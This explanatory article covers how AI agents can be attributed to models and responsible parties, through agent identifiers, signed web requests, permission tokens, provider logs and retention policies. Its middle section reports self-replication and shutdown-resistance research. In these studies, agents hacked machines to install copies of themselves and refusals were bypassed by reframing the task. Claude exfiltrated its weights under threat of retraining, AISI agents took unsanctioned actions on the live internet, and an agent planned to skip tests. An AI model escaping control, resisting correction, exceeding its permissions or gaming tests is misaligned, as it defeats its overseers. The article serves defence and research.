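# Identifying AI Actors: Agent Identifiers, Cloud Customer Verification, Watermarks and Provenance

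## What it means to identify an AI actor

Identifying an AI actor means establishing that an AI system took an action, which system it was, and who is responsible for it. An AI actor is any AI system that takes actions with effects in the world, whether or not a person directs it. It is usually an agent, a program built around a language model that plans a series of steps and carries them out with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Companies, governments and researchers have proposed several ways to trace this activity, including credentials that agents would present, identity checks on people who rent computing power, hidden patterns in AI-written text, and signed records of where a file came from.

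An outside observer, such as an engineer at a network operator, might notice that someone is taking over servers, copying very large files between them and renting more machines with stolen money. The traffic leads to a country whose government no longer controls most of its territory. The culprit could be a militia raising funds, a criminal gang, a foreign intelligence service that finds the place convenient, or an AI system with no person in charge. The same tools work for all of them, and any of the human groups might have handed part of the work to an AI.

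Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, describe a milder version of the problem in ordinary organisations, where most users, and even administrators, may not know whether a person, an agent or both performed an action. They attribute this to online identity being based on accounts. A log links an action to a login, an internet address or a session, and the account's owner is presumed to have acted or written the script that did. That presumption is less reliable for an agent, which can log in once and then perform thousands of actions across several services, for more than one person, while managing other agents.

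### Four levels of attribution

Attribution means establishing who or what did something. For AI actors it has four levels:

1. that an AI acted, rather than a person or an ordinary script;
2. which model it was;
3. which deployment or account, meaning the particular running copy, or the customer login through which somebody used it;
4. which person or organisation answers for it.

Suppose a hospital finds an intruder in its booking system. The intruder read each error message and rewrote its attack within seconds, all night, so the hospital's engineers conclude that it was an AI, but they cannot tell which one. A specialist matches the style of the leftover code to one company's model, but millions of people use that model. The company searches its records and finds the account that sent the requests. The account is registered under a name from a stolen passport, so the person behind it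 remains unidentified.

Investigators may also reach the levels out of order. A gang member who confesses to the police settles the fourth level but may not know which model the gang's software used.

### Telling one AI from another

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, distinguish two problems that are both called "identity". Thin identity links an AI's action to a human principal, the person or firm on whose behalf it acted. They compare it to the rules that require banks to link payments to named people. Thick identity tells AI agents apart, so that each name refers to one lasting entity with a coherent set of goals.

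Their example is set in 2030. A man lets his AI assistant speed up his home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of cheap open-source agents to probe nearby access points. Three months later the FBI arrives because the man's network has been piggybacking on a defence contractor's. The open-source agents no longer exist. An agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" authorised one of the routings, and nobody claims that agent.

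The name an agent gives is weak evidence of its identity, since it can give any name. Arbel and colleagues expect people to exploit this, because anyone who uses an AI risks liability for what it does and so has some reason to prefer agents that are hard to trace. Criminals already hide behind shell companies and stolen identities, and starting a new copy of a model is far easier than obtaining either.

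Thin identity would be enough for a court that only wants to find the responsible human. Arbel and colleagues want thick identity as well because they think the law will have to deter AI agents directly, and a penalty doesn't deter if it falls on the wrong agent. They illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a case where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna does not restrain Betty. If each twin is content so long as either gets her way, Anna can confess to everything while Betty carries on. The twins should be counted as two agents in the first case and one in the second, but the count depends on goals that an observer cannot see.

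Identical copies make AI actors even harder to count. Two copies with the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) have the same skills and much the same habits, so a trait that identifies the model fits both. They differ only in what each has read and done, which depends on whether someone copied the weights alone, the weights with their standing instructions, or the whole conversation so far. Once the copies diverge, it is unclear which is the original. Arbel and colleagues also point out that some agents exist only for the length of a small task, that models from rival companies can work as one team, and that an agent may continue while its owner replaces its weights and instructions piece by piece. Inspecting the weights helps little because researchers mostly cannot interpret them.

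There is a little evidence on whether models treat their copies as themselves. Researchers at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, told models that a machine held their only copy and that they would never run again after a shutdown. Models that had already resisted shutdown resisted it more. Arbel and colleagues interpret this as a sign that some models' self-interest extends to their copies, but the effect of changing one passage in a prompt is weak evidence for that.

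An investigator can set aside the philosophical questions about identity but still needs to know how many copies of the AI there were, because shutting down one copy won't end the incident if others are running.

As a remedy, Arbel and colleagues propose the "algorithmic corporation", a legal entity that AIs run and named humans own. It would hold property and make contracts, and an AI would have to present the corporation's digital certificate for any of this to have legal effect. AIs would join because they need money and computing power, which the corporation can own. This gives an agent that trades openly a real reason to join, but an agent that steals its computing power has much less use for a certificate.

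### Where the model runs

The location of a model's weights strongly affects how far up the four levels an investigator gets. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

A vendor-hosted model runs on the servers of a provider, which ties each request to an account and can cut that account off. A self-hosted model runs on machines that its user controls, with no provider in between. People who self-host usually choose open-weight models, such as the Chinese Qwen models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download.

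The "user" in that arrangement could be the AI system itself. An AI system self-exfiltrates when it copies its own weights out of its developer's control. If a vendor-hosted model did this, the copy would be self-hosted, and the former provider could no longer log its activity or shut it down. Self-exfiltration does not apply to open-weight models, because their weights are already public.

A collapsed state is a country whose government can no longer keep registers, enforce law or police networks in much of its territory. The fourth level of attribution normally depends on those functions, because someone has to look up a company's owner, serve a court order or visit an address.

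### The idea of rogue replication

In July 2023 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed a forerunner of the idea called "autonomous replication and adaptation". Pan and colleagues set it out in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). In METR's scheme, a model makes money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, spends it on computing power, copies itself and adapts to whatever it encounters. The associated tasks were modest by present standards, such as installing GPT-J, an early open-weight model, on a rented server. METR explicitly did not require the model to exfiltrate its weights or escape from its developer.

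The current name, rogue replication, dates from METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026), METR defined autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat. In rogue replication, an AI system runs and multiplies copies of itself, and obtains the resources for them, outside anyone's control. A self-spreading program that a criminal releases and still directs is different because the criminal controls it, and the fourth level of attribution leads to that criminal.

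When nobody is in control of a system, it is less clear what an investigator would find at the fourth level. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies that deploy agents across organisational boundaries, treats rogue replication as a failure to retire old software. Copies that a company believes it has switched off keep running as a "shadow population". In this account, their actions are still attributable to the company that first deployed them, even though it no longer oversees them and nobody else can enforce a shutdown. The investigator might therefore find someone who can pay damages but cannot stop the system. If the population grew from an open-weight model that an unknown person downloaded and started, there may be nobody to pay damages either.

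### What tests of self-replication have shown

Early tests of whether AI models could copy themselves broke the task into parts. RepliBench, published in 2025 by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), has tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, exfiltrating weights, installing a model on new machines and keeping it running there. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Nobody had yet tested it on the whole sequence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reports that models still struggled to pass identity checks, set up lasting copies and get past realistic security.

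Air and colleagues report later AISI figures that show measured self-replication capability rising from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. AISI has since tested related skills, and in March 2026 it introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether agents can break out of the sealed environments where researchers test them.

Other researchers ran the copying step from start to finish. Pan and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model direct access to the destination, and it replicated itself in 70% of attempts. Air and colleagues, at Palisade Research, required the agent to break into the destination first.

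Each main run used two containers, sealed compartments that behave like separate computers. One held the agent and a set of model weights, and the other held a web application with a single deliberate security flaw. The agent was instructed to exploit the application, extract login details for the machine it ran on, and install a working copy of the model along with its harness, the software through which a model runs commands. The agent had to find the flaw and choose a method by itself. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

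The Qwen models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models could not access theirs, which stay on their providers' servers, so they installed the largest Qwen model instead.

| Model | Weights copied | Runs | Refusals | Working copies, as a share of runs without refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | its own | 124 | 77 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | its own | 26 | 1 | 0 of 25 (0%) |
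| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | its own | 31 | 0 | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 59 | 11 | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen | 36 | 0 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen | 43 | 6 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen | 40 | 4 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen | 50 | 3 | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen | 127 | 42 | 0 of 85 (0%) |
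| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen | 82 | 46 | 12 of 36 (33%) |

The percentages leave out refusals, which raises the success rates of some models. The largest Qwen model succeeded in 7% of its runs when refusals are counted. But refusals were a weak barrier, because presenting the task as a hacking contest or a safety evaluation could get around them, and anyone can train them out of an open-weight model. The exact rates are imprecise because each model had only a few dozen runs, but the rise from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 within nine months is too large to be due to chance. Most of the rise came from better copying, since Opus 4 already gained full control of the target in all 36 runs but nearly always failed to get the new copy working.

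Copies could make further copies. In the container tests, again excluding refusals, 9% of second-step runs and 6% of third-step runs produced another working replica. The researchers also placed Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada and gave it one prompt. It broke into a machine in the United States and installed itself there. That copy did the same in Finland, and the next one in India, each time through a different flaw. The three break-ins took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention, and the researchers then stopped the chain.

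Most of the replicas had all the weights and needed no outside service to run, so no provider would have had a record of what they did next. Defenders could still notice the transfer, which was about 119 gigabytes for the largest model, or the new model server's heavy use of graphics processors. Air and colleagues doubt they would notice in time, because the agents used several transfer methods, legitimate AI companies move models around every day, and one replication takes 30 to 60 minutes while the median company needs 10 days to detect an intrusion. In a minority of successful runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public library of models, which is more traceable because the company has server records.

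These were easy targets. Each application had one simple flaw and no firewall or intrusion detection, and stored login details where real applications rarely keep them. The prompt also named the target. An agent on the open internet would have to find a vulnerable machine with enough graphics memory to run the model, and Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main bottleneck. They did not test the search, or whether a copy could pay for anything or survive for weeks while people tried to remove it. Their results suggest that the better models can already do the copying step, but leave open whether a copy would survive.

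The companies' own rules, by contrast, now give autonomous replication less weight. Anthropic's safety policy once listed it as a trigger for stricter safeguards. The 2024 version demoted it to a checkpoint, and the 2026 version dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved autonomous replication from its tracked capabilities to a research category, so it no longer delays a release.

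### Being able to and trying to

All of this concerns capability, meaning whether a system can replicate if it tries. A test that orders the agent to copy itself cannot measure propensity, meaning whether the system would try without being told to.

Most of what is known about propensity comes from staged situations. Zhang and colleagues (2025, cited by Air and colleagues) gave models control of a server cluster and put them under operational pressure, and over half of the models attempted to replicate. Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents stating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to exfiltrate its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a newer test in which an automated process keeps scaling down the services an agent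 has deployed, and researchers watch whether the agent responds by replicating. Such experiments identify circumstances that trigger the behaviour but provide little evidence of how often those circumstances occur. AISI reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations up to 2025, even as capability rose.

In July 2026, AISI was running a cyber security challenge 122 times across several models when its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. In 10 of the runs, an agent had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations, with 19 actions in total. AISI contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it, and did not report that any agent had copied itself. Still, the incident weakens the assumption that agents confine themselves to the targets a test provides. In September, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6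 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulation more often than the company's earlier models.

Identification was easy in that case because AISI had started the agents itself, on its own systems, and could examine the runs to see what each agent had done. Whoever needs to identify an agent will not always be the one who ran it.

### Whose cooperation a measure needs

An outside observer has to rely on someone to identify an AI actor, and the proposed measures differ in whom they rely on. An agent identifier is a verifiable credential that names the agent and usually its operator or provider. It works only if the agent presents it. A watermark is a statistical pattern placed in model output for a detector to find. It needs the cooperation of whoever runs the model, which may be the AI system itself if it is self-hosted. Content provenance is a signed record, attached to a file, of who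 made and edited the file and how. It also needs cooperation, because someone has to sign the record.

An intermediary can sometimes identify an AI that is trying to stay hidden. A provider may keep an activity log of an agent's inputs, outputs and actions. An investigator can then plant a canary, which is distinctive content that the agent will read, and ask the provider to search its logs for it. Customer verification requires a provider, such as a company that rents out computing power, to establish who its customer is before and during service. All of these methods fail if the agent never uses the services of a company that is willing to help.

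A fingerprint is a trait of a model's output or behaviour that identifies the model, although nobody put it there for that purpose. Anyone who can observe enough of the activity can look for it, without help from the AI or an intermediary. Fingerprint tests can make mistakes, which researchers measure with a false-positive rate, the share of innocent cases that a test wrongly flags. A fingerprint may also stop at the second level, because it can identify the model as Qwen without showing which of the thousands of machines with Qwen on them was responsible.

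## Agent identifiers

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early version of agent identifiers, alongside real-time monitoring and activity logs. Deployers, the companies that run agents for users, would attach the identifier to an agent's outputs. It could be a watermark on an image or an extra line in the header of a request to another company's software.

The proposal for agent identifiers leaves several choices open, including who can see the identifier and whether it names a particular agent or only discloses that an agent was involved. The identifier could also link to an "agent card" describing the underlying model, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people and companies behind it. A regulator who heard of an agent running financial scams could then take the identifier from the transactions, look up the card and ask the deployer to shut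 the agent down.

### What an identifier contains

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an identifier refer to an instance, which is roughly one user's chat session with one system. The system's name would be too broad, because two sessions with the same model can behave very differently if an attacker has hijacked one of them. The paper compares the identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and can be used to look up its maintenance history.

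An ID in their scheme has an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier is a string with one part for the system and another for the instance. They suggest the attributes should include the system's documentation, a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created this one or that it created.

Tracking instances soon gets complicated. If a user asks for a second version of an answer and then continues both conversations, each branch needs its own ID and a link to their common ancestor. A fine-tuned model needs a new system identifier that links to the old one. A user can break these links by pasting an old conversation into a new session. Counting copies, a difficulty Arbel and colleagues raised, therefore depends on keeping these records, which a deployer can do only for the copies it runs.

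In most cases, the deployer would issue the ID. The agent's user, other agents and the services the agent uses would read it, while auditors and regulators might get it later from records. They need not all see the same information. For example, if an ID includes the user's legal name, it may be right to show the name only to government authorities.

Anyone reading an ID also needs some assurance that it is genuine. Encrypting the ID in transit stops others from altering it, and a digital signature shows who wrote it. Showing that the ID belongs to the agent presenting it is harder, because an attacker could attach someone else's genuine ID to their own agent. Chan and colleagues suggest cryptographically binding each ID to particular outputs. Even then, the ID's contents may be wrong. Chan and colleagues note that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without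 updating the model's original documentation.

Chan and colleagues give the example of a user whose agent creates sub-agents at several deployers, all of which make scam phone calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with its record of the call. When victims complain, the police follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and its user. They concede that the police could trace internet addresses instead, so the IDs might only save time. The scammer could also choose deployers that don't issue IDs, unless the telephone company refuses to connect agents without one.

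By 2025 the proposal had become part of a larger one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the ID from two things it might carry, identity binding and certification. Identity binding ties an agent to a legally recognised person or company, which supplies what Arbel and colleagues call thin identity. Certification is a signed claim about the agent, for instance that it deletes sensitive information after use. Somebody has to be able to revoke such a claim, and the paper leaves open when they should do so, since a claim about an agent's behaviour may become outdated as the agent keeps running.

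A certificate is also only as trustworthy as its issuer. Chan and colleagues give the example of TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. They cite a 2009 study by Edelman, which found that sites with TrustARC's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

### A signed web request, step by step

The most concrete scheme so far is Web Bot Auth, in which automated programs sign their requests to websites. Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, and Sandor Major of Google are writing the specification. Their *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) describes a procedure that would work as follows for a travel company whose agent compares fares on airlines' websites.

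1. The company generates a pair of keys. The private key, which the company keeps secret, makes signatures, and the public key checks them. The company publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own website.
2. When the agent requests a page from an airline, its software signs the request with the private key. The signature covers at least the airline's domain name (or the full address of the page) and the address where the company publishes its keys. It also has a creation time and an expiry time, ideally no more than 24 hours apart.
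3. The request goes out with three extra header lines. They contain the signature, a list of what the signature covers and which key made it, and the address of the published keys.
4. The airline's server looks for the public key in its own records. If the key isn't there, the server downloads it from the address in the request.
5. The server checks the signature. The check fails if anybody has changed a covered part of the request or signed it with a different key.
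6. The airline applies its own policy. It might accept the request, slow the agent down or refuse. If it wants a signature and got none, its server should answer with error 403, "Forbidden". It can answer with 429, "Too Many Requests", when the same signature turns up too often.

Meunier and Major require servers to look up the address and the key together in step 4. If the airline's server stored keys without noting which address each came from, an attacker could get his own key into the store with an ordinary signed visit, then sign a second request with that key while giving the travel company's address. The server would find the key and accept the signature, and the airline would blame the travel company, which could not detect the fraud because nobody had contacted its website.

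A valid signature shows that somebody with a key published at that address signed the request. Meunier and Major say it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. Of the four levels of attribution, the signature does not identify the model or the individual agent, and it only partly identifies a responsible party, by linking the request to whoever controls the web address.

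The signature may not even show that the agent sent this particular request. If it covers only the airline's domain name, anyone who intercepts it can reuse it for any page on that site until it expires. The signature also doesn't protect the contents of a form the agent submits unless the company adds a digest of them to what it signs.

Only the company can revoke a key. It does so by removing the key from the published list, and each website stops accepting the key once it has downloaded the new list. An airline that has trouble with the agent can block the company's address, but the company can abandon that address and start again at another. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the scheme for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests".

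### Permission tokens and decentralised identifiers

The airline would not be able to tell from the travel agent's signature whether a customer had asked for a booking. Delegated authorisation tokens address this problem. Under OAuth, the common standard for them, a user logs in to a service and authorises a program to act in their account. The program receives a token, which usually expires quickly, and the service can see whose account it is and what the program may do there. But Chan and colleagues point out that each token is specific to one service. It cannot be used to link an agent's activity at the airline to its activity at a bank, or to link a sub-agent to the agent that created it.

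OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A), a proposed extension of a widely used login protocol, would put an agent's identity and permissions into one token. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), illustrate it with an imaginary hospital whose agent submits insurance claims. The hospital registers the agent with an identity provider, which issues a signed token. The token names the agent, the hospital, the underlying model, the employee who delegated the work and the only action the agent may take, submitting claims.

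The insurer checks the signature and confirms with a registry that the identifier is still active. When the agent starts requesting a patient's old insurance records, the insurer sees that the agent lacks permission, blocks it, warns other healthcare organisations and contacts the hospital. The hospital's logs show that a malicious prompt had hijacked the agent. The example works because the hospital is honest and reachable, and because the hijacked agent kept presenting its own token.

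Decentralised identifiers do not need an identity provider. The owner creates the identifier from a public key, and anyone with the matching private key can prove that they control it. Other parties can sign credentials about the identifier; for example, an auditor might certify that the agent it identifies passed a test. A shared registry, usually a blockchain, stores the identifiers and a record of revoked credentials.

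Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, prefer this arrangement because agents are copied and retired at machine speed, across platforms that do not trust one another, and have no obvious common registrar. But without a registrar, nothing limits how many identifiers one party can have, and they assume that an adversary can register valid ones at negligible cost. By itself, a decentralised identifier therefore only lets a service recognise a keyholder it has dealt with before. Any further assurance about the keyholder has to come from whoever signed the credentials.

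None of these keys is part of the model. An operator can replace the model and keep signing with the same key, so the model's name in a token is usually only the operator's claim. Ramil and colleagues want to tie the identity to a cryptographic hash of the model and compare the agent's behaviour with what its record predicts. Mittelsteadt and colleagues think it is feasible for a cloud provider to attest to what it is running, but report that this is not yet widely deployed. Attesting to an agent's whole running environment is harder, because the environment changes whenever the agent calls a tool or starts a sub-agent.

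### Standards and adoption in 2026

Meunier (2025) announced the early Web Bot Auth drafts in May 2025 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. An IETF working group has since taken on the work. The version of 1 September 2026, a working draft by Meunier and Major, is intended to become a standard but is not yet one. A companion draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), revives the agent card in a modest form, as a file in which an operator states its identity, purpose, keys and how many requests to expect.

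There was little agreement outside the IETF. In May 2026, Mittelsteadt and colleagues found dozens of incompatible frameworks and no clear frontrunner. Microsoft, Cloudflare and the login company Okta had products that identified agents in some form, but these did not fully work together. Mittelsteadt and colleagues looked to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the IETF and the OpenID Foundation to help the industry agree on a common baseline.

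Payments seem to be somewhat ahead. Mittelsteadt and colleagues mention financial firms piloting purchases by agents. In *Know Your Agent* (2026), Tom Loosemore of the consultancy Public Digital describes early payment schemes that combine a signed instruction from the customer, a tightly restricted means of payment and a proper record. Loosemore doesn't know whether the same approach will suit benefits or healthcare, where a wrong action has different kinds of consequences.

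Adoption is hard to capture in a single figure, but according to the IAPS report, most agents in the spring of 2026 operated without a persistent identifier that others could verify.

### The case for critical infrastructure

Mittelsteadt and colleagues want governments to start with critical infrastructure, especially healthcare and finance, because agents are arriving there early and attacks do serious harm. They cite a study by Neprash and colleagues that associates ransomware attacks on hospitals with a 34–38% rise in deaths among patients in hospital. These sectors also have regulators who could require identifiers under existing rules. American healthcare systems, for instance, must already give each human user a unique name or number. Agent providers have little reason to issue identifiers while nobody reads them, but large hospitals and banks could create enough demand for them to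 do so.

The report presents identifiers mainly as a source of data for defenders. With them, an insurer can learn what each agent normally does and notice when one requests unusual records or works at an unusual rate. After an incident, several organisations can search their logs for the same identifier. Identifiers help most when an attacker hijacks or misuses a legitimate agent, as in the 2025 s1ngularity attack, in which malicious prompts turned harmless agents into tools for stealing credentials.

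Mittelsteadt and colleagues concede that most agents on attacker-hosted models will carry no identifier. Such models include open-weight models that attackers run themselves, and would also include a model that had copied itself to a machine of its own. They argue that identifying the legitimate agents still helps, because defenders can then concentrate on the rest.

### What a missing identifier proves

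How much this helps depends on how many legitimate agents carry an identifier. Call that share *a*, and suppose that rogue agents never carry one. A rogue agent then lacks an identifier with probability 1, and a legitimate agent lacks one with probability 1 − *a*. By Bayes' rule, a missing identifier multiplies the odds that an agent is rogue by the ratio of the two:

odds after = odds before × 1 / (1 − *a*)

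The middle column of the table gives this multiplier if rogue agents never have a credential. The last column gives it if half of them present a stolen or borrowed one.

| Legitimate agents with an identifier | Multiplier if no rogue agent has one | Multiplier if half of rogue agents have one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 90% | 10 | 5 |
| 99% | 100 | 50 |

When only 10% of agents carry identifiers, a missing identifier is nearly worthless as evidence. Mittelsteadt and colleagues think identifiers become useful once a plurality of agents carry them. That may be true of the data identifiers provide about the agents that carry them, but adoption has to be close to complete before a missing identifier is grounds for suspicion.

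Lacking an identifier can make an agent 100 times more likely to be rogue and still leave that unlikely. Suppose a bank deals with 10,000 agents, one of which is rogue and has no identifier, and 99% of the others carry one. About 100 legitimate agents will also lack an identifier, so any agent without one has only about a 1% chance of being the rogue. A security team could check them all, but a missing identifier alone would not justify accusing anyone.

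The calculation also assumes that the bank knows which visitors are agents. Agents that work through an ordinary browser can look like human customers, who carry no agent identifier either. If the same bank also has 90,000 human visitors and can't tell them from agents, the rogue is one of roughly 90,100 visitors without an identifier, and the multiplier falls from 100 to about 1.1. The bank therefore first has to detect which visitors are AIs, which is the lowest level of attribution.

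Adoption will also vary between groups. A hobbyist's agent on a home computer is less likely to have an identifier than a large company's agent. If only half of legitimate self-hosted agents have identifiers, then a missing identifier only doubles the odds that an agent known to be self-hosted is illegitimate, regardless of the adoption rate across all agents.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest monitoring the ratio of identified to unidentified traffic, because a sudden shift might indicate an attack by many agents at once.

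### Stolen and borrowed credentials

If a share *s* of rogue agents present a valid credential, the multiplier for a missing one becomes (1 − *s*)/(1 − *a*). The multiplier is 1 when rogue agents are as likely as legitimate ones to have a credential, so a missing credential is then no evidence either way. At low adoption the multiplier can fall below 1, as in the first row of the table, which means a missing credential makes an agent slightly more likely to be legitimate.

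A valid credential becomes even weaker evidence when rogue agents can also hold one. If no rogue agent has a credential, a valid one shows that the agent isn't rogue. If half of rogue agents and 99% of legitimate agents have one, a valid credential only about halves the odds that the agent is rogue. The two shares would probably rise together, because a stolen credential becomes more valuable as more services demand one.

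An attacker can get an agent ID by stealing a private key or hijacking an agent that already has a credential. A user can also lend an ID, or use it to buy something for an agent that has none. Chan and colleagues compare this to adults buying alcohol for minors, but expect some owners to hesitate because the borrower could ruin the ID's reputation. An attacker who frequently changes credentials gives defenders little time to connect incidents.

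A stolen credential also leads investigators to the wrong party. Chan and colleagues warn that innocent users could be accused and lack the expertise to show that the ID system failed, and they advise against treating an ID as conclusive evidence. Investigators can still get useful leads from the real owner, who may be able to say when and how the key leaked.

### Refusing agents without identifying them

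A bank can refuse a transfer from an unidentified agent without learning who sent it. This matters for a rogue system, which has to pay for computing power or steal it. Chan and colleagues thought services could influence agents that no deployer controls, because even a self-hosted agent has a reason to get an identifier if banks and other important services require one. An agent that can't get one has to find a human helper, steal a credential or use services with looser rules. A stolen credential works only until somebody reports it and the services block it.

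Proposals differ on how strictly services should refuse agents without IDs. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want critical infrastructure operators to require an ID from every external agent. Chan and colleagues recommended in 2024 that services still admit agents without IDs, perhaps with a limit on how many requests they can make. In 2025, Chan and colleagues suggested a separate channel for agents, which a service could close during an incident while people continue to use the ordinary one.

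All of these depend on agents using the access route meant for them. Loosemore therefore recommends limits on the action itself that apply to whoever is using the account. Examples include a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer before anything irreversible, and a way to undo mistakes. Loosemore considers a logged-in session evidence that someone controls the account, but not proof that a human is acting.

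Refusing agents that lack credentials does not prevent break-ins. The self-replicating agent that Air and colleagues tested, for example, entered each machine through a security flaw.

### Privacy, exclusion and the power of issuers

An identifier that follows an agent everywhere also reveals a lot about its user. Services could record which agents they interact with and build profiles, as advertisers do with cookies. Attackers could use the same information to target agents that have access to valuable accounts with malicious prompts. Keeping detailed identity records for a long time is also hard to reconcile with the principle in European data protection law that organisations should collect no more data than they need.

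One response is to keep the user's name out of the identifier. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only when there is a legal reason, much as internet providers do in criminal investigations. In some cases it may be enough to show that a real person is responsible without identifying them, which is the purpose of personhood credentials. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point to zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that could let an agent prove it has permission for a transaction without revealing who gave it. These methods exist, but they add complexity and few organisations use them for this purpose.

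Identifiers could also exclude people from services. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home has no deployer to issue one. Services might also rank users by traits that correlate with fraud, and refuse people who have done nothing wrong. Important services might admit only agents from approved companies. Chan and colleagues give the example of a user who needs an agent that works in a language with few speakers, which those companies may not offer. Such a restriction would also give the companies power over everyone else, and they could demand intrusive logging as a condition of use.

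Their model for avoiding this is Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues free security certificates to websites. A similar body could issue identifiers to anyone who runs an agent. They also suggest voluntary standards, requirements only for high-risk services, and, instead of a ban on people who don't use identifiers, lighter legal liability for those who do.

Free, automatic identifiers would help hobbyists a lot, but rogue agents could get them just as easily. In the formula above, *s* would rise towards *a*, and neither a missing identifier nor a valid one would be much evidence of whether an agent is rogue. An issuer can prevent this by checking who the applicant is, but that brings back the privacy problem and lets the issuer turn people away. Services could require checked identifiers for large payments and similar actions and accept free ones elsewhere. A website could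 still use the free ones to recognise an agent it has dealt with before, which is all that Web Bot Auth is meant to allow.

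## Activity logs and tracing an agent to an account

An agent can easily operate without an identifier, but it usually leaves records with other parties. The provider that runs the model, the operator that runs the agent, and any tool or website the agent uses may each keep an activity log.

### What each log records

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that tells an agent to reduce cancellations. The agent finds that guilt-laden messages work and escalates until it is harassing a customer. The model's provider has the text the model received and the messages it produced, filed under the company's account. The company may have a fuller record, including which tools the agent used. The customer's email service has only the messages, their times and the sending address.

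| Who keeps the log | What it can show | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Prompts, responses, times, sessions and the customer account | What the agent did with the responses |
| Operator | Instructions, tool calls and their results, stored memories, sometimes the model's reasoning | Actions that bypassed the logging software |
| Tool or website | Requests, logins, internet addresses and what changed as a result | The model, the session and the provider account |

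In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recommend that developers and deployers keep activity logs and give them to investigators on request, along with documentation of the system and its tools. They particularly want the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Public databases of AI incidents usually omit it. In one evaluation of an OpenAI agent, the chain of thought showed that the agent planned to cheat by skipping tests. But they also cite Baker and colleagues, who found that penalising a model for such reasoning can lead it to hide what it is doing.

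An investigator may need several logs to follow one agent. Chan and colleagues note that a user can start a new agent with an old one's instructions and memory, so the investigator has to read both agents' logs together. They also expect some harms to appear only after an agent has stopped running, which is a reason to keep its logs after that.

### How long providers keep logs

OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for most uses of its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models. These logs may contain prompts and responses. OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect someone from harm. Approved customers can choose "zero data retention", which excludes their prompts and responses from the logs.

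Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives 30 days as the normal limit for keeping API inputs and outputs, whereas its *API and data retention* describes a default of keeping no conversation content for most models. The company may keep content for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag it, so records of sessions that looked harmless at the time are the most likely to be missing.

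The providers have recently disagreed about logs for their most capable models. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days' retention for its Mythos-class models, even for customers who previously had zero retention. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt hoping one will work.

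OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews another solution, in which an automated system looks for patterns across requests and reports only the type and severity of any problem to OpenAI. The prompts stay on the customer's machines or are encrypted with keys that the customer controls. Such a system could still detect an attack, but if a victim described one, OpenAI would have no readable prompts to search for it.

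If a victim notices an intrusion after 10 days, for example, a log kept for 30 days should still include it. That leaves 20 days to identify the provider and ask it to preserve the records.

### Making tampering evident

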